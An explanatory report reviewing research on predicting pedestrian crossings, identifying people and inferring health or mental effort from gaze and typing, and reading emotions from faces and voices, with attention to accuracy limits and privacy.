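A program can do well on one video collection by learning patterns specific to its streets and cameras. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) trained eleven methods on one collection and tested them on another. Every method did substantially worse when it moved between the PIE and JAAD collections, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the share of pedestrians who crossed.

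They also ran an easier test that averaged the predictions of three copies of each method. Each copy had trained on a different collection, so one of the three had always trained on footage from the same collection as the test. Even so, AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 on PIE, from 0.51 to 0.63 on JAAD-behaviour and from 0.56 to 0.76 on JAAD-all, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The best result on JAAD-all came from VGG16, a standard image network that used only the last frame. The results were weak partly because the researchers had to leave out the car's speed, which only PIE records exactly.

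Pretraining, which means first training a network on a large collection of other material, helped. A video network pretrained on sports clips, then trained and tested on PIE, reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the same network without pretraining. The average gap between its confidence and how often it was right also fell, from 0.205 to 0.026. A small gap is important if a car is set to brake when the predicted probability reaches a certain level.

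Researchers have since tried several remedies. Li and colleagues' V-PedCross trains a large network on computer-generated traffic, then uses it to train a smaller one that needs only the pedestrian's bounding box. A simulator can produce any number of dangerous crossings, which are usually too rare on real streets to learn from. The published accuracies are 0.89 on PIE, 0.61 on JAAD-behaviour and 0.82 on JAAD-all. Always giving the more common answer would score about the same on both JAAD sets. A later version is more selective about what it transfers from simulated to real scenes. The method in Azarmi's thesis instead accumulates evidence over time to make the predictions steadier.

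Ashayer and colleagues scored the risk that a prediction was wrong by measuring how far each new case lay from the training data. Excluding the 20% of cases with the highest risk scores raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94 on the first version of PSI and from 0.71 to 0.75 on the second. A car on the road can't exclude pedestrians with high risk scores, but it can slow down for them.

These results don't show how well a program trained in Toronto would do in Warsaw or Lagos. Rahman and colleagues trained and tested ADAPT separately on JAAD and PIE, without training on one and testing on the other, and Li and colleagues also report results for each collection on its own. Their figures of around 0.9 are for new pedestrians on streets much like the ones in the training videos.

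### What Waymo's cars use

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes part of its method in *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving*. Key points are positions on the body, usually joints, and the cars locate them in three dimensions using sensors that include lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the company, the direction a person's head is facing often indicates where they plan to go, and the direction of their body shows where they are already heading. Key points also help the cars interpret the hand signals of cyclists and traffic controllers, and recognise someone from an arm or leg visible between parked vehicles.

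Waymo gives the example of people in San Francisco who often wait at the very edge of a crosswalk, looking as if they might step in front of the car, and then cross behind it. Waymo says its cars prepare for both possibilities. That may be safer than choosing the likelier one, since a car can plan a path that works in either case. Waymo's system can't be ranked against ADAPT or MFT, because Waymo gives no figure for how often its predictions are right and the system uses other inputs besides key points.

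Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It says they were in 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury (82% fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance in those areas, regardless of who was at fault. For crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, it reports 55 fewer (95% fewer), which implies that about 3 happened when about 58 would have been expected.

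Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports a 93% reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians over 220 million miles to March 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from predicting intentions. The cars also look in every direction at once and never drive drunk or tired. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that the cars need several kinds of sensor, not just cameras. Noticing a pedestrian half a second earlier could prevent a collision even if the car could not infer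 what the pedestrian intended to do. According to Quartz, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Crash counts also leave out unnecessary braking. A car that slowed to a crawl whenever someone stood at the kerb would hit very few people, however badly it predicted their behaviour. To measure how much prediction helps, Waymo would have to run the same cars with and without it, probably in simulation, and count both collisions and unnecessary stops.

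### Rare behaviour and gestures

Crossing in front of a fast-moving car is the most dangerous behaviour in the test data and among the rarest. Of the 692 PIE test samples in which the car was going faster than 30 km/h, only 25 showed someone who went on to cross. PedFormer's average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.16 in these 692 samples, compared with 0.95 when the car was stationary. Much of that difference arises because people crossed far less often when the car was moving fast. Ranking people at random would give about 0.04 at high speed and 0.79 at a standstill. PedFormer therefore did better than chance at high speed, but most of its alarms would be false at any threshold low enough to catch most of the people who crossed, and 25 crossings are too few to measure its performance well.

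Gestures are hard to interpret partly because the same one can have opposite meanings. Khindkar and colleagues list both a pedestrian who signals to the car to stop and one who gives way to it, and a raised hand could mean either. Waymo cautions, on its page about key points, that a person may signal one thing and then do another. The training data offer limited help, because JAAD and PIE sort hand gestures into only a few types, such as greeting and yielding, and PIE does not record nods.

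General-purpose AI models could in principle draw on wider knowledge of what people mean. Jing and colleagues gave several models from 2024 and 2025 a series of still frames from PSI and the same instructions as the human annotators. All of them struggled to tell which way the pedestrian was moving. GPT-4o noted that one pedestrian was holding coffee. In another scene, it predicted a crossing because people near bus stops often cross informally, though the picture did not clearly support that prediction. In Bayesian terms, it gave more weight to the prior than to the evidence about this particular person. Those models are now old and were given no video, so little can be concluded from the result about current models.

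### People who never agreed to be filmed

This research depends on recording people who happen to be in the street. The 110 drivers in the PSI project agreed to have cameras in their cars, but the pedestrians in those 70,000 encounters had no choice about being filmed. Jing and colleagues have published the PSI collection, and JAAD and PIE are also public. Someone who walked through Toronto on a day of filming may therefore appear in a research collection, along with strangers' guesses about whether she wanted to cross.

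Waymo says its key-point technology "doesn't identify an individual person" and is used to recognise that someone is there and where they may be going. This limits what the car infers, since it doesn't need to identify people at the kerb. But the assurance covers only the key points, which the car derives from sensor recordings that may show much more. A long enough series of these joint positions also records how a person walks, which can help identify them.

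Contextual integrity offers one way to separate these uses. Pedestrians expect drivers to look at them, and a car that estimates their next step and then deletes the images stays close to that expectation. If the company keeps the footage to train later models or gives it to the police, the footage is used outside the setting in which pedestrians expected to be seen. Unlike a security camera on a building, a passing car has no fixed place where a sign could warn people about the recording. Some prediction methods need less information about each person. V-PedCross's smaller network uses only the position and size of a box around each pedestrian, though its weak results on JAAD suggest that using less information makes predictions less accurate.

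## What do eye movements, typing and cursor movements reveal?

Headsets and computers can record someone's eye movements, typing and cursor movements for hours, whereas a passing car observes a pedestrian for only a second or two. The software often also has a record of what was on the screen. In short tests, these signals can identify people very accurately. They are less reliable as evidence of what someone is thinking or whether they are ill, and results often get worse outside the laboratory.

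### What the sensors record

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film the reflection on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. The reflection shifts relative to the pupil as the eye turns, and after a short calibration the software can use that shift to work out where on a screen the person is looking. Software then divides the recording into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot for at least 50 to 300 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations, which last 10 to 100 milliseconds (Langner, Toreini and Maedche, *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States*, 2025). Trackers also measure pupil size, which is related to mental effort and arousal but also changes with the light. According to Eyes4ICU, a research project on eye tracking, five minutes of recording can contain tens of thousands of data points.

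A keyboard log records when each key goes down and when it comes up, so an eight-character password produces 16 time stamps. Software uses these to calculate how long the typist held each key and how long they took to reach the next. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, used 42 such measurements for a password of that length. A cursor log lists positions and times, which give the cursor's path, speed and pauses. Someone undecided between two buttons may move towards one before clicking the other. A pause may also reflect indecision, or the person may be reading or away from the computer.

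People can decide where to look, but they can't control their pupils or the tiny tremors of their eyes, and most of their blinks are involuntary. A sudden movement can draw their gaze before they decide to look. Controlling their gaze for long is tiring, and the effort may show up in the recording. A typist can slow down on purpose, but she would struggle to adjust how long she holds each key by a few hundredths of a second all day. The cursor is the easiest of the three to control because a person can let go of the mouse, although the software will then record a pause.

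### Recognising a person

Researchers test whether a signal identifies someone in two ways. In verification, a person claims to be the owner of a device and the program accepts or rejects the claim. In identification, the program picks the person out of a group. Researchers usually summarise verification with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the program wrongly rejects owners as often as it wrongly accepts strangers.

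Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) ran the largest test of verifying identity by gaze, reported in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*. They used recordings of 9,202 people from a virtual reality headset with eye tracking about as good as that of the Meta Quest Pro, a consumer model. They trained programs on recordings of 6,747 people and tested them on the other 2,455, using 20 seconds of each person following a jumping dot. The best program had an equal error rate of 0.04%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 0.04% of strangers and wrongly rejected 0.04% of rightful owners. With a stricter threshold that let in one stranger in 50,000, it rejected 2.4% of rightful owners.

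Much of that accuracy may not come from behaviour at all. A headset first estimates the optical axis, which runs through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. It then calculates the line of sight with a formula fitted to each user during calibration. The researchers varied which of these the program received:

| Information about the eyes | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Line of sight, one eye | 8.53% |
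| Line of sight, both eyes | 3.73% |
| Line of sight and optical axis, both eyes | 0.08% |
| Only the difference between the two axes, both eyes | 0.27% |

The difference between the axes depends largely on the shape of the eye and on the calibration, so the program may be recognising people by these more than by how they habitually move their eyes. Each person's two recordings were also made a short time apart, and Lohr and colleagues expect worse results with longer gaps.

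Identification is harder because each extra person is someone else the program could pick by mistake. In *Through the looking glass*, Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026) used a small neural network to identify people from their gaze as they watched a video in a headset. It was right 96.6% of the time among 407 people, and they conclude that the uniqueness of eye movements "scales with the population". Lohr and colleagues, however, found that identification became less accurate as they added people, and estimated that it would be no better than chance among about 148,000. That estimate is rough, because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the data and comes from a weaker program trained on fewer people. Even with the best program's stricter threshold, searching a million users would produce about 20 false matches. But a company that already knows which household a headset belongs to only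 has to choose between a few people.

Typing can also identify people. *TypeNet* (2020) trained a network on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people and tested it on up to 100,000 others, who typed whatever text they liked. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey, reports that a later program had equal error rates of 0.75% on physical keyboards and 2.35% on touchscreens.

Parkinson and colleagues got much worse results with passwords. They had 85 volunteers type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks, and compared four methods of recognising the typist. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the typing was compared with samples from the same week. After seven weeks they ranged from 25.5% to 37.1%, so even the best method was wrong about a quarter of the time. A password provides few keystrokes, and the least accurate method, which was modelled on TypeNet, had only about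 51 people to learn from in each round. Some of the change over time may come from practice, as people get quicker at typing an unfamiliar password. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) cautions that studies differ too much in their data and set-up for their error rates to be compared directly.

### Mental states, personality and health from gaze

Researchers have linked eye movements to interests, age, gender, native language, personality, drunkenness and drug use, and to conditions such as dyslexia, autism, depression and Alzheimer's disease. The evidence is strongest for what someone looked at and for how long, because eye trackers measure this directly. Why they looked is less certain, since a long look at a face may mean the viewer likes it, dislikes it, recognises it or is confused by it.

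There is also fairly good evidence that sleepiness and drunkenness can be detected from the eyes, since both change how the eyes move. Sleepy people blink differently and their eyelids droop, and researchers have worked on detecting these signs for more than two decades. Mental effort is harder to infer because, although it widens the pupils, pain, excitement or a darker room can do the same.

The evidence on personality is thin. Langner and colleagues found 90 studies that used machine learning to infer states or traits from the eyes. Only four dealt with personality traits, compared with 25 on emotions and 21 on mental workload. The studies had 46 participants on average, and only seven took place in everyday surroundings.

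Langner and colleagues did not compare the programs' accuracy because the studies had tested them in too many different ways. Some studies tested programs on people who were not in the training data, while others split up the recordings without keeping each person's together. If recordings of the same person are in both the training and test data, a program can recognise the person and repeat the label it learned for them. People are so identifiable from their gaze that this is a real risk, especially when a program is predicting traits, which don't change between recordings.

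Most claims about health rest on differences between groups, and these may be too small to diagnose anyone. Suppose that people with depression differ from others on some measure of gaze by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. If both groups follow a bell curve, the AUC is only 0.64. A large enough study would easily detect the difference, but a headset that used it to label users would often be wrong.

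### Assistants that follow the eyes

*GazeMind* (2026) describes a program that estimates how hard a person is thinking, so that smart glasses could hold back notifications at a bad moment. The researchers recorded 152 people solving written problems, playing a card game and doing a memory task with spoken letters. Every 15 to 30 seconds, the participants reported their mental effort. The researchers grouped the answers into low, moderate and high, and used the language model GPT-4o to predict the level from five seconds of gaze data.

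On 46 people whose data it had not seen, the program was right 62.7% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Seven conventional methods scored only 33% to 38%, so what they learned from some people's eyes barely transferred to others. The language model did little better until it had more context:

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaze measurements only | 39.6% |
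| + rules for interpreting gaze in this task | 45.3% |
| + a profile of the user's usual eye behaviour | 49.1% |
| + three labelled examples from the same task and similar users | 62.7% |

The rules help because the same gaze pattern can have opposite meanings. Short fixations suggest low effort when someone is skimming an easy text, but high effort when they are tracking several moving objects in a game. The profile helps because some people naturally have large pupils or blink a lot. Each new user has to complete a short calibration with easy and hard tasks to create it. The study did not test whether people were better off when glasses acted on the estimates.

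The reading assistant that Danry and colleagues built improved readers' recall of facts, but the study had only 36 readers, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 13.5 percentage points. Readers also spoke fewer words to the assistant (57 on average, compared with 83 for the text-only version), perhaps because they had less to explain. When shown two accounts of their difficulties side by side, 23 of the 36 preferred the one based on their gaze to the one based only on the text. If readers had no preference overall, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 13% of the time.

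For the harder passages, readers no longer rated the gaze-based account as more accurate. The researchers suggest that both versions flag the same things when a text is difficult for nearly everyone. Eye tracking also missed some kinds of difficulty. One reader had not understood how the earth's plates relate to the layer beneath them, and doubted that eye tracking could ever detect that. Another reader skimmed a passage because he already knew the topic, and the assistant wrongly inferred that he needed help.

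### Typing and Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease slows and stiffens movement, which can change how long a person holds down each key. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* combined the results of 25 studies of typing and several disorders. For Parkinson's disease, the pooled AUC was 0.85. Programs that analysed typing identified 86% of people who had the disease and correctly ruled it out in 83% of those who didn't. The figures for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment were similar, but came from only about ten programs. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any one program's accuracy.

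The most impressive results come from *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement*, which reports an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. The study had 103 participants, 32 of whom had mild Parkinson's.

NeuroQWERTY, a program that uses key hold times to detect Parkinson's disease, performed worse outside the clinic. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.83 when people typed in a clinic and 0.76 when they typed at home or elsewhere in daily life. According to *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom*, the program caught 73% of patients at home and correctly cleared 69% of people without the disease. The correlation between its score and a standard clinical rating of movement symptoms also fell from 0.50 to 0.34.

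If an email provider tested 10,000 users with the accuracy measured at home, and 100 of them had the disease, the test would flag 73 of those 100 along with 3,069 people who didn't have it. Only about one in 43 flagged people would be ill. A doctor could follow up with an examination, but an insurer that acted on the test alone would be wrong about nearly everyone flagged.

### Drivers who look away

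A car that warns a distracted driver has an easier task than a reading assistant. It only has to detect with a camera that her eyes have left the road, and doesn't need to work out why. The warning is clearly useful because a car travels far while the driver looks away. In the 3.5 seconds that EU rules allow before the warning, it travels about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. Just below 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds, and the car can travel more than 80 metres.

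A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Detecting drowsiness also takes more inference than detecting a glance away, because the system has to judge a gradual change. It can use a camera to check for long blinks, drooping eyelids and slower eye movements. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 also requires a drowsiness warning, which can work without a camera by analysing how the driver steers.

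It is less clear how many crashes these warnings prevent. Of the 90 studies that Langner and colleagues reviewed, four were about detecting distracted drivers and two were about detecting fatigue. Such studies measure how often a program recognises the driver's state, and many driving studies use simulators. A correct warning may still come too late, and a driver who gets one whenever she checks a mirror may learn to ignore the warnings or switch them off. The EU made the distraction warning compulsory in all new cars too recently for crash records to show much effect. A convincing test would compare crash rates for similar cars with and without the system, driven by similar people over similar distances.

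The same regulation requires the warning systems to process the data in a closed loop, keep no more of it than they need and delete it immediately after processing. Nobody may pass it to third parties. These limits apply to the required warning systems, so they don't determine what a haulage firm may do with a separate camera it installs to watch its drivers.

### One recording, several uses

Headsets track the eyes partly to save computing power. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so a headset can draw that part of the image sharply and the rest more coarsely, a technique called foveated rendering. In *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues (2023) also list many other uses of the same data, including controlling menus, studying attention and confirming a user's identity. They point out that gaze reveals more when combined with a record of what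 the person was looking at, which the headset also produces.

A headset needs only the current gaze point to draw the image, and it could discard each point a moment later. The identity test by Lohr and colleagues needed 20 seconds of gaze points. Profiling someone's interests would require a longer history, along with a record of what was on the screen at each moment. What a recording can reveal therefore depends heavily on how long the company keeps it and what else it stores. The calibration data is an exception, because a headset has to keep it to track the user's gaze accurately. Lohr and colleagues' results suggest that this data may by itself help identify the user.

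One example is the HTC Vive Pro Eye, which *GAZEleak* (2026) lists among headsets that use gaze mainly to improve rendering or animate a user's avatar. The same model recorded the 407 people whom Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis identified. Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses have no eye tracker, but its Orion prototype and Aria Gen 2 research glasses do.

Sending gaze data to an AI assistant creates another copy of it. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) warns that the gaze data people give to generative AI can reveal their emotions and even medical conditions. Danry and colleagues' glasses sent a language model pictures with the gaze point marked on them, so a remote server received both the eye movements and what the person was looking at. Bozkir and colleagues cite a finding that people are more willing to share eye-tracking data for research or with a public health agency, which fits the idea of contextual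 integrity. Someone who accepts eye tracking to get a sharper picture has not agreed to have the data used to assess their health.

Typing data can also serve several purposes. A bank might record key hold times to check a customer's identity, and neuroQWERTY uses the same measurement to look for signs of Parkinson's disease.

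## Can emotions be read from faces and voices?

Software can detect many facial movements and reproduce some of the emotion labels that onlookers would choose, but it is much worse at estimating what a person actually feels. Video can show whether someone crossed a road, but it can't confirm what they felt, so the results depend heavily on who supplied the emotion labels used as ground truth.

### From posed photographs to software

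To build a typical emotion-recognition program, developers collect photographs or clips, and annotators label each one with a word such as "anger" or "happiness". A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, then learns to reproduce the labels. In the doctoral thesis *Emotional privacy*, Prégent (2026) points out that many people in the early photographs were pretending to have an emotion because they were told to. The pictures were close-ups that left out where the person was and what had just happened.

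This design owes much to the US psychologist Paul Ekman. His basic-emotion theory holds that a few emotions each have their own facial expression, shared across cultures, although social rules can lead people to hide or alter it. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* describes how Ekman and his colleagues prepared a well-known 1969 study. They searched 3,000 posed photographs for those that showed "only the pure display of a single affect". People in several countries then matched the chosen photographs to six emotion words. Agreement was generally high in the United States, Brazil and Japan, and lower in Papua New Guinea. But the researchers had removed the ambiguous faces, so the study could not show how often ordinary faces are ambiguous.

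In the 1970s Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into 44 small movements. Scoring one minute of video by hand took about an hour. In 1992 Ekman and several computer scientists described how a neural network might do the work instead. Their example network took in the 900 pixels of a small picture of a face and learned to output a label. They lacked a large collection of labelled faces, which researchers later built.

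Campolo argues that machine learning then changed what counted as an emotion. In Ekman's experiments, a label was a person's judgement about a face. Machine-learning researchers came to see emotion as a signal hidden by habit and convention, which a program could extract, perhaps better than a person could. They could then take a program's success at predicting labels as evidence that the labels described something real inside the person. But a program can predict labels accurately even when the labels describe nothing real. For example, it could learn to predict an astrologer's character readings from people's birth dates.

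### Does a scowl mean anger?

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence that six emotions have characteristic faces, such as a scowl for anger. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability, which corresponds to recall) and whether the face is rare when the emotion is absent (specificity). Without specificity, precision will be poor. They also asked whether the results hold across cultures and situations. They counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

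The link between emotions and their expected facial expressions was weak. The largest analysis cited combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The correlation between the expected face and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. For most emotions these results are better than chance, but a program that relied on the expected face to detect an emotion would miss most episodes.

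Few studies had reported how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion, so specificity was mostly unknown. People can produce a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes when they are not happy, although many regard it as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighters said they were.

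The evidence from remote societies is often overstated. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, describes how Ekman asked people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in situations such as the death of their child. It says Americans recognised these faces "with high accuracy". Barrett and colleagues report that accuracy was 73% for happiness and 68% for sadness, but 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, when guessing among the six words offered would score about 17%. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in remote societies. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea also interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which supposedly shows fear, as a threat.

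The results also depend on the task. The table gives some of the ratings from the review, where "unsupported" means below 20%.

| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, spontaneous faces | Weak | Unknown |
| Developed countries, posed faces | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Developed countries, viewers choose a word from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Developed countries, viewers use their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |
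| Remote societies, viewers use their own words (since 2008) | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Asking viewers to choose from a short list of emotions raises agreement because those who would have said "puzzled" or "determined" have to choose something else. A program with only seven or eight possible answers has the same limitation.

### The same face in a different story

Even professional actors often don't make the facial expressions the theory predicts. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. Volunteers rated the emotions in the written scenarios, and trained coders recorded the facial movements. The actors scowled in about 30%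 of the anger scenes, and only about half of their scowls came from anger scenes.

Even that precision depends on how common anger was. Of the 604 scenes, 128 (21%) were angry, and the figures imply that the actors scowled in roughly 8% of the others. Suppose office workers scowl at the same rates but are angry only 2% of the time. In 1,000 observations, a program that treated every scowl as anger would flag about 6 angry moments and wrongly flag about 79 others. The real rates in offices could be quite different, especially if people scowl when they concentrate.

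Other volunteers rated the faces either alone or with their scenarios. Ratings of a face with its scenario correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). The face still mattered, but the scenario mattered more for every emotion except anger.

Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* describes a close-up in which a woman appears to be in terror or pain, but the full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The actors' study is limited because it used still photographs of people performing. A moving face might be easier to read, and people may behave differently when they aren't acting.

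### Regularities across cultures

The psychologist Dacher Keltner is one of the main defenders of the view that expressions have shared meanings. After Barrett criticised that view in a newspaper, Keltner co-wrote a reply defending the evidence that people everywhere interpret faces in similar ways. But a 2017 paper by Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, denies any "one-to-one correspondence" between sets of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. Both sides therefore accept that the facial expression of an emotion varies, and they disagree about how much.

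In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, a study associated with Keltner and Alan Cowen, tens of thousands of people in six countries mimicked facial expressions and reported what their own expressions meant to them. A neural network trained to predict these meanings, while ignoring physical appearance and context, identified 28 distinct dimensions of expression. Their meanings were 63% preserved across the six countries. This is good evidence that faces carry more shared information than six categories can capture.

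Because the people in the six-country study were mimicking expressions, it mainly shows what expressions mean to people. It is not evidence that a person making one of these faces feels the emotion. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer the feeling behind them, and how others respond to the expression itself, whatever the person feels. Companies that sell emotion recognition usually claim to infer the feeling.

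The findings don't support the simpler products either. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's website as saying that eight states, including contempt and surprise, are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". If the meanings of 28 dimensions are only 63% preserved across six countries, eight universal categories are too few and too rigid.

A more promising reply is that programs should combine the face with the voice, the body and the situation. Barrett and colleagues partly agree. They suggest measuring many signals from the same person in many situations, because weak cues may be more informative in combination. So the weakness of fixed templates doesn't prove that every learned program will fail. Prégent describes newer systems that combine video with speech, heart activity or brain waves, and training datasets that include spontaneous behaviour.

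According to Barrett and colleagues, though, hundreds of experiments have failed to find a reliable pattern of bodily changes for any emotion. When people are angry, for example, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same. In 2025 the company Neurologyca nevertheless announced Kopernica, a product that it said could interpret emotional and cognitive states "with scientific precision". To support such a claim, a company would have to test its product on new people in everyday situations and compare the results with what those people felt.

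### Voices, video and language models

Few tests make that comparison. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested programs trained on observers' labels of podcast speech against speakers' reports of their own feelings. One test collection, MuSE, contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Immediately afterwards, the speakers rated their activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

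| Program and source of the correct answer | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech program, observers' labels | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Speech program, speakers' own reports | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text program, observers' labels | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Text program, speakers' own reports | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The speech program could estimate how excited people sounded to observers, but not how excited they said they felt. Timing could explain part of this difference, since observers rated segments of about 12 seconds while speakers rated the whole monologue. But human observers did no better than the program at matching the speakers' own ratings. Even when the researchers averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, agreement with the speakers was −0.18 for activation (how excited they felt) and 0.35 for valence (how positive they felt). A better program trained on the same observer ratings would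 therefore match the observers more closely, but not necessarily the speakers.

The results were better on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, where the speech program scored 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence against the actors' own reports. But the actors rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves, so they had seen and heard what an observer would.

Programs did best when the content mattered to the speaker. The language model gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8 for valence on the MuSE monologues with the highest personal significance, but close to zero on those with low significance. The same model had assigned the significance ratings, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors, so this finding needs an independent test. It is plausible, though, because someone describing a bereavement reveals more emotion in words than someone discussing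 a hypothetical question.

Other studies also find that observers' emotion labels often differ from those of the people they observe. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service interactions, annotators' labels had an average agreement of 0.21 with participants' own, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Annotators often missed admiration, fear and relief. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that both human and language-model annotators matched people's own labels poorly. Combining 28 emotions into seven broad groups did not solve the problem, so the annotators were not just confusing similar feelings such as annoyance and anger.

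Researchers have mostly tested multimodal language models, which can process pictures or sound as well as text, in a different way. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models 6,500 video clips, each with a list of possible answers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recognition score of 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%. Audio-Reasoner, a much smaller model that used sound and text but no pictures, scored 38.1%. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. But the correct answers came from existing datasets, where the labels generally record annotators' judgements, so a higher score would not show that a model had correctly identified what the people in the clips felt.

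A model can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. GPT-4o scored only 27.8% on recognition, but the researchers' automated judge accepted 79.8% of its reasoning steps, the highest share of any model. The judge was also GPT-4o, which may have raised that share, although its scores closely matched human experts' scores on a sample. A manager who reads a careful description of someone's furrowed brow and tense voice may trust the conclusion more than they should.

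### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide larger errors for some groups. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue found that commercial emotion-recognition software tended to attribute more negative emotions to black people's faces than to white people's. That result is too old to describe current products, but it is a reason to test those products on each group separately.

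Bias can enter through the labels, because people's judgements depend partly on the faces they are used to. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which children and adults sorted faces, ranging from neutral to scowling, as "calm" or "upset". Those who had seen more scowls needed a stronger scowl before they chose "upset". Annotators from different surroundings might therefore label the same photograph differently, and a program would learn its annotators' habits.

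There is less evidence on disability. Facial paralysis and Parkinson's disease can restrict how a face moves, so a program trained on other people's faces may detect no emotion even when the person has strong feelings. For people blind from birth, Barrett and colleagues rated the reliability of the expected facial expressions as unsupported to weak. That rating describes how people move their faces, not how often software is wrong, but it is a reason to test products on blind people before using them to judge anyone.

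In 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw emotion recognition from general use in its face-analysis service. It cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups, and privacy. It planned to keep the feature for limited purposes such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. Other companies continued to develop the technology. Prégent recounts that at an OpenAI event in May 2024, ChatGPT responded to a researcher's face by saying he seemed "happy and cheerful".

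### Misjudged or exposed

Some critics of emotion-recognition tools argue that the tools don't work, so people suffer consequences for feelings they don't have. Others worry that the tools do work, or soon will, and that people can no longer keep their feelings private. Better accuracy would ease the first concern but make the second worse.

Programs would have to improve greatly to stop misjudging people. Suppose a future program catches 90% of angry moments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If office workers are angry 2% of the time, 1,000 observations would produce 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong, even though the program would be far better than one that relied on scowls.

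Prégent argues that "fully functional" emotion-recognition tools, which don't exist yet, would cause harms beyond those from errors and careless handling of data. Early developers worried that people could "conceal their true feelings" and preferred theories that seemed to offer a way around this. But people often have good reasons to conceal what they feel. In the customer-service study, annotators sometimes chose "neutral" when participants said they were annoyed. A researcher would count that as an error, but a customer trying to stay polite might be glad the annoyance went unnoticed.

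Attempts to improve accuracy can also reduce privacy even before they succeed, because a program that uses someone's situation, voice and heartbeat has to collect more about them than one that uses only their face. If El-Tawil and colleagues are right about personal significance, programs will also work best on the subjects that matter most to the speaker, which may be the ones people are most selective about sharing.

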